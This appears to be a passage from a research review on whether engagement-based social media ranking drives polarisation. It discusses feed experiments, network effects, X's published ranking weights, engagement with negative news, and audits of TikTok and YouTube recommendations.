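The finding of no effect on Facebook became controversial because Meta, its owner, had taken emergency measures to calm the platform around the election. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* describes these measures as changes to the active algorithm meant to reduce polarisation, and objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them.

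Thorp and Vinson (2024) revisited Guess and colleagues' paper in *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in *Science*, which had published the paper. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wrote that Meta's measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. A letter in the same journal argued that the paper may have overstated the case that algorithms did not contribute to polarisation.

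The emergency measures changed what the experiment compared, although the random assignment is still valid. If Facebook's algorithm was milder than usual, the two feeds probably differed less than they would have at another time. If the algorithm was demoting untrustworthy content unusually strongly, that could also help explain why people saw more of it in the chronological feed.

They may not explain the whole result, though. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in attitudes when people on X turned the algorithm off in 2023. Garcia (2023), commenting on the original papers in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that they showed the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarise people. That conclusion is safer than the claim that algorithms did not help polarise people, because removing a cause doesn't always reverse its effects.

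### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things for different lengths of time, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | What people saw | How they felt | What they came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, one sitting | Engagement ranking compared with chronological | More anger and hostility | Angrier, but also happier, after each tweet | Worse view of opponents after each tweet |
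| Piccardi and colleagues, 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer hostile posts | Less angry and sad while scrolling | Warmer toward the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 7 weeks | Algorithm turned on | More activists and entertainment, less news | No effect on wellbeing | More conservative; no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 7 weeks | Algorithm turned off | The reverse | No effect on wellbeing | No change |
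| Guess and colleagues, up to 3 months | Algorithm turned off | More political and untrustworthy content; less incivility on Facebook | – | No detectable change |
| Kalra, 1 month | Random posts | 27% fewer toxic posts | – | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues, up to 6 months | Five alternative feeds | More constructive posts or news, depending on the feed | No effect on wellbeing; slightly worse experiences | Slightly less polarised |

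The difference is probably due in part to what replaces the removed content. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes almost everything at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased political content, and these changes could have had opposite effects on polarisation. An experiment of this kind can therefore show no overall effect even if hostile posts affect polarisation.

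The measured effect also depends on the kind of belief. Gauthier and colleagues point out that party loyalty and feelings toward the parties are hard to change over a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current news story are less settled. Their experiment would have shown no political effect if it had measured only affective polarisation.

Platforms also differ in ways that are hard to predict. Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds reduced the average time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's usual ranking apparently did not maximize time on the site. Politics is unusually prominent on X, and three of the experiments took place there or on its predecessor, Twitter, so their results may not apply to platforms with less political content. The timing also varied. The Facebook and Instagram studies coincided with a tense election, while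 Kalra describes the period of the TipTop experiment as calm.

Longer experiments haven't produced larger effects. After five months, Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 points in the gap between the parties. If feelings toward the other party changed by two points every week, they would have changed by about 40 points in that time. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different feeds and measures, but it suggests that the effect levels off quickly, as it would if people were strongly attached to their existing attitudes. Stray and colleagues also reached people only on desktop computers. Participants presumably saw unchanged feeds on their phones, which would have reduced the effect.

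It is also unclear whether hostile posts attract more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts up or down had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent. On these results, engagement ranking would favour political posts, but not hostile ones in particular. However, Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed. This may be because the ranking used many signals, including replies and whether someone lingered on a tweet for two minutes, and hostile posts may do better on some signals than on others.

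### Effects that spread between users

Nearly all these experiments gave different feeds to separate individuals, so they miss effects that travel through the network.

Suppose each user's sentiment is a weighted average of their own starting state (5%), the feed (15%) and their friends' sentiment (80%). A new ranking lowers the intensity of the feed by 0.20. If only a few users get it, their sentiment falls by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, because their friends' sentiment doesn't change. If everyone gets it, their friends' sentiment falls too, and each user's sentiment eventually falls by 0.15, five times as much.

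If half the population received the new ranking, and treated and untreated users had the same mix of friends, those friends would lower sentiment in both groups by 0.06. The new ranking would lower the treated group's sentiment by a further 0.03. Comparing the groups would reveal only that 0.03 and miss the larger effect.

In this example, the full effect is the individual effect divided by one minus the weight on friends, so the individual effect leaves out more when people influence one another more strongly. If the weight on friends were only 7%, the rough figure for a feed's influence in the 2014 Facebook experiment, the full effect would be about 8% larger than the individual one. Small individual effects rule out large network effects only if users influence one another this weakly.

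Besides affecting users through their friends, a ranking that applies to everyone changes which posts succeed, so people who want an audience may start writing differently. Milli and colleagues note that this could also have affected the chronological feed in their study, because it consisted of posts by people who had already learned what Twitter's algorithm rewards. The accounts users follow may also partly reflect the algorithm's earlier recommendations. If so, a comparison with today's chronological feed would understate how much the algorithm has changed what people see.

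Kalra's experiment largely avoided such effects by design. Only 1% of TipTop's users got random posts, so creators had little reason to change what they made. Users also rarely follow one another, and recommendations hardly depend on social ties. This makes the estimates for individual users cleaner, but they don't show what would happen if the whole platform switched to random posts.

Stray and colleagues expect their feeds to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone. They cite related experiments in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising content, and argue that creators would adapt too. This is plausible, but their design can't test it. A change that improved one platform could also make another worse. On TipTop, the users most interested in toxic content spent more time elsewhere.

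D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, because participants who shared a ranking affected one another through it. To measure influence between friends as well, researchers could assign different rankings to whole communities that have few ties to one another. They would then compare communities instead of individuals, and would need many communities. Browser extensions let researchers run experiments without a platform's cooperation, but only on people who install them. Changing the feeds of entire communities would almost certainly require the platform's help, which researchers rarely get, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out.

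## Observation of deployed feeds and of the users who supply hostility

The models assume a recommender that maximises reactions, users who react according to a simple formula, and sometimes a hostile user who never changes. Researchers can check each assumption by observing real platforms, without running an experiment.

### What X's ranking adds up

X is the easiest large platform to check because it has published much of its ranking code. In documentation from May, X (2026) lists 15 reactions that its model predicts for each user and post. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying or lingering. The other four are choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

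$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

X published its working weights in August 2026. The table lists the main ones, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and their equivalents in replies.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Equivalent in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by copied link | 20 | 4 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 | 0.8 |
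| Repost | 1 | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −6.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −8.6 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −11.8 |
| Report | −234 | −46.8 |

The weights in X's code multiply probabilities, not counts. X's developers added a note explaining this after some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence.

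Under these weights, a hostile tone can raise or lower a post's score. If rewriting a post angrily raises the chance of a reply from 1% to 2%, the score rises by 0.05. That gain disappears if the rewrite also leads about one more viewer in 860 (0.12 percentage points) to mark the post "not interested".

The deduction from a post's score depends on the viewer. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party probably won't report them, so for that viewer the posts' scores drop by almost nothing. The negative weights therefore resemble the models' penalty for a mismatch between user and item. Pagan and colleagues' penalty differs because it applies to emotional content whether or not the user likes it.

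### How far "engagement-only" fits

All 15 terms in the score are predicted reactions, and none is a survey answer or a quality rating, so "engagement-only" describes the score fairly well if "engagement" includes unfavourable reactions.

It describes the finished feed less well. According to Antipov, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. It also boosts some posts by little-known authors. Separate filters remove some posts entirely and stop others from reaching people who don't follow the author.

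The weights also change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. Negative feedback already had a high weight in 2023. A reply that year counted 27 times as much as a like, according to an analysis by Messing cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). By August 2026, a reply counted 10 times as much as a like.

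Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives one user's reading of the code from early December 2026. By then the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight on a like had risen proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. One expected "not interested" therefore cancelled 79 expected likes instead of 86.

Mick also found that X had built, but not switched on, a rule it calls "negativity". The rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. It uses people's reactions as a sign of negativity, so it could also demote a useful warning that many people repost but few like.

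Published ranking weights aren't enough to determine what users see. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 places where running code depended on something missing from the release, including the working values of 30 ranking weights. The August 2026 release supplied weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code, or tell from the weights whether the model predicts more replies to hostile posts.

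X may shift its ranking further toward attention. In October 2026, Elon Musk said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This could benefit both furious posts that people read to the end without replying and long, calm ones.

Other platforms publish less. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) describes YouTube's system as optimising for predicted watch time. Facebook's 2018 change favoured posts that started conversations between friends, but it is poor evidence of what the platform rewards now.

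### Do negative posts earn more reactions?

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) found in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* that negative news posts on Facebook received about 15% fewer emoji reactions and likes and 13% fewer comments than other news posts, with no significant difference in shares. They analysed 6.1 million posts published by 97 news organisations in six countries between 2020 and early 2024. About one post in eight was negative.

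These are total counts, which depend on how many people saw each post. If Facebook showed negative posts to 20% fewer people, for example, 15% fewer reactions would mean about 6% more reactions per viewer.

Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson, in *Sentiment-Driven Differential Engagement*, avoided this problem in 2025 by dividing reactions by views. They used 5.8 million tweets that 1,806 US news outlets had posted between December 2022 and May 2023. For each outlet, they compared the reaction rates of its negative tweets with those of all its tweets, using the measure

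$$\delta = P(\text{negative tweet has the higher rate}) - P(\text{negative tweet has the lower rate})$$

Fox News had a δ of 0.11, which means that, if we ignore ties, a randomly chosen negative tweet from Fox News had a higher reaction rate than a random tweet from the same outlet 55.5% of the time. CNN's δ was 0.01, practically no difference. δ doesn't measure how much higher the reaction rates of negative tweets were.

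Across all outlets, positive and negative tweets both tended to outperform their outlet's average, and their overall effects didn't differ significantly. Neutral tweets usually did worse. This fits the idea that people react to exciting content of either kind, but the classifier measured only whether a tweet was positive or negative, not how exciting it was.

The type of reaction differed more. Positive tweets drew more likes, while negative ones drew more retweets, replies and quotes. Under X's August 2026 weights, one extra expected reply counts as much as ten extra expected likes. The formula therefore gives more weight to some of the reactions that negative news attracts, although people's habits may have changed since 2023.

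Audiences also reacted differently depending on how partisan the outlet was. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson classified 453 outlets on the far left or far right as hyperpartisan. For these outlets, negative tweets raised reaction rates most, while for the rest, positive tweets did. The difference shrank slightly when the researchers compared tweets on the same topics, but remained significant.

The study inferred the type of audience from the publisher, so some readers of hyperpartisan outlets may be moderates or opponents. Dividing by views also doesn't correct for how X chooses who sees each tweet. If X shows negative tweets mainly to people likely to react, those tweets will have high reaction rates even if most people would ignore them.

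The target of a negative post may matter more than its tone. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) compared politicians' tweets expressing hostility toward other parties with tweets supporting their own side. The hostile tweets got about 3.2 times as many likes and 1.7 times as many retweets. A report of a fatal flood is also negative, but it gives readers no opponent to condemn, so a study that groups such reports with insults could easily miss the extra engagement that insults receive.

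### One engagement function may not fit everyone

In most of the models, every user has the same engagement function. If hyperpartisan audiences favour negative posts and other audiences favour positive ones, engagement ranking could move the two groups in opposite directions.

In the earlier example of negativity bias, a feed that stayed 0.1 above its users' sentiment raised that sentiment from 0.3 to 0.87. With the same settings, a second group whose feed stays 0.1 below their sentiment, or at 0 when it can't go lower, falls to about 0.04 if the two groups don't influence each other.

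If 10% of users are in the angrier group, average sentiment falls from 0.30 to 0.13, even though that group becomes far more extreme. The average rises only if more than about 31% of users are in that group. The sizes of the two biases are invented, but the example shows why a measured negativity bias in one audience doesn't imply a general drift toward anger.

### Who supplies the hostility?

Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson's data also show how unevenly attention is distributed among news publishers.

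| | Hyperpartisan outlets' share |
|---|---|
| Outlets | 25% |
| Followers | 35% |
| Tweets | 17% |
| Views | 43% |
| Likes, retweets, replies and quotes | 69% |

Tweets from hyperpartisan outlets got about 3.7 times as many views each as tweets from other outlets. Larger followings explain only part of this, since the hyperpartisan outlets had about 1.6 times as many followers each.

Hyperpartisan outlets accounted for a much smaller share of negative content than of reactions. On average, 29% of a hyperpartisan outlet's tweets were negative, compared with 19% for other outlets. If these averages hold across all tweets, hyperpartisan outlets posted only about a quarter of the negative news tweets. Removing these outlets would leave most negative news in place, but it might remove most personal hostility, which the classifier did not measure separately.

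This unevenness could lead people to overestimate how common hyperpartisan outlets are. Someone who judged by the tweets people view would put them at 43% of outlets instead of 25%, and judging by reactions would give 69%. These figures are calculated rather than drawn from a survey of what people believe, but they show how a feed can give a false impression even if every post in it is genuine.

### Are they the models' stubborn extremists?

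The hyperpartisan outlets resemble the models' extremist in that they have a settled editorial line and don't average their views with their readers'. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' suggestion that stubborn agents might represent media sources. But an extremist with a sentiment of 1 would post only highly emotional, negative content, while about 71% of the average hyperpartisan outlet's tweets were neutral or positive.

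It is also uncertain whether they persist. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson divided their 167 days of data into four periods and found the same difference between audiences in each. This is evidence that readers responded consistently, but not that publishers' tone stayed fixed.

Some accounts may stay hostile only because hostility brings more engagement, as when a politician gets three times as many likes for attacking opponents. A new ranking could change what these accounts post, but if an account would stay hostile regardless, the ranking could change only how many people see its posts.

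Users also influence each other differently in the six-user network than on X. The network's extremist affects others only through a shared feed, whereas X's model predicts each viewer's reactions separately. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. An angry user's clicks should therefore have little effect on a calm user's feed.

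Hostile accounts on X are more likely to influence calm users through their own posts. The ranking limits this in some cases. For example, Mick reports that a post labelled as an insult aimed at a person never reaches the main feeds of people who don't follow its author. Followers can still see it, and a hostile post that doesn't get this label can spread if enough people seem likely to reply.

The simulated French Twitter users who always posted negative messages resemble the users who supply hostility on deployed feeds more closely than the extremist in the six-user model does, because they influenced others by posting.

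### Following recommendations on TikTok

Auditors study how feeds change over time by running accounts that imitate users. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) created 68 such accounts. Each searched for videos on an assigned topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 that matched its interests. It then scrolled through TikTok's main feed for up to an hour a day. A language model selected the videos the account would like, based on their descriptions and transcripts.

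In one group, 32 accounts began with only a divisive topic, and half of the accounts on each topic supported one side. Over the next 15 days, they watched and liked videos that matched their topic and side, and any cooking videos that appeared. The table gives the total number of videos that eight accounts received on each topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none appeared |
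| Vaccines | 126 | A few at first, then mostly cooking |
| Flat Earth | 735 | Rose at first, then cooking took over after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose quickly to 60–80% of the feed and stayed high |

Popularity alone can't easily explain these differences, because vaccines and US politics had similarly popular hashtags. TikTok may treat topics associated with misinformation differently. But the accounts also liked every cooking video they saw, so they helped cause the shift toward cooking. An account that ignored recipes might have received more videos about vaccines.

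Pecher and colleagues found no drift toward either side of US politics among accounts that supported only one side. TikTok mostly showed these accounts videos from their own side, with occasional ones from the other. Because the accounts liked only videos from their own side, the result mainly shows that TikTok learned their preference and continued to follow it.

Another four accounts liked videos from both sides. Their political feeds were about 85% left-leaning at the start of the nine-day test and about 90% by the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may have contributed by making left-leaning videos more popular.

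The audit measured the topic and political side of videos, not their emotional intensity. Its results would not change if a feed replaced calm right-wing videos with the same number of furious ones. The audit therefore neither supports nor rules out the predicted drift toward extreme sentiment.

### Conflicting results on YouTube

Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think* describes a study by Marc Torrens and Carlos Carrasco-Farré of more than 300,000 YouTube videos and about 1.7 million recommendation links between them. The researchers found that links from centre-right videos tended to lead to more extreme right-wing ones, a pattern associated with anger and uncertainty. They also found that links between the left and right favoured extreme content from the other side, which was associated with disgust and sadness.

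Audits of YouTube's short videos found almost the reverse. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started with videos about the South China Sea and a Taiwanese election. After the first recommendation, videos became much less relevant to the starting topic, and the feed moved toward entertainment and other non-political videos. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* cites audits in which emotionally negative videos became rarer further along the chain of recommendations, although right-leaning accounts received more radical content.

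These results can all be correct because the studies measured different things. A map of links counts a link from a moderate video to an extreme one regardless of how many people follow it. An automated chain follows recommendations that a real viewer might reject. Long political videos and short clips may also attract people in different moods.

Older findings may no longer hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results were valid only for a short time. Pecher and colleagues also note that early YouTube studies found that recommendations led toward extreme content, while more recent ones found that they led toward mainstream videos. The difference could come from changes in the methods, the algorithm or both.

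### Why observation can't separate the feed from the user

Suppose the share of hostile videos in both a person's feed and their viewing rises from 10% in June to 20% in July. The feed may have offered more of them while the person's taste stayed the same. An election may have made the person angrier, and the feed then adjusted to what they watched. Or the feed may have made the person angrier, as the models predict. The platform's records could look the same in all three cases.

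Researchers would need to know what the same person would have watched in July if the feed had not changed to separate these explanations. The order of events helps only a little, because even if the person clicked on angry videos before the feed offered more, earlier recommendations could have created the interest.

Even a large difference between heavy and light users wouldn't show that the feed made anyone more extreme, because people who already enjoy hostile videos may spend more time watching them.

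Automated accounts solve part of the problem because their designers fix what the accounts like. In the models' terms, every automated account has a stubbornness of 1. Any change in its feed must therefore come from the platform or from what people are posting. But fixing the accounts' preferences also removes the feedback loop that matters most to the prediction, so these accounts can show that a feed becomes more hostile but not that it makes anyone want hostility.

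Researchers could make these accounts more realistic by giving them the viewing histories of real people. If an account that only followed recommendations then saw fewer hostile videos than the person went on to watch, the person's own choices would probably explain much of the difference. This comparison would still miss any influence the feed had before the researchers copied the history, because the feed might already have partly shaped the person's tastes by then.
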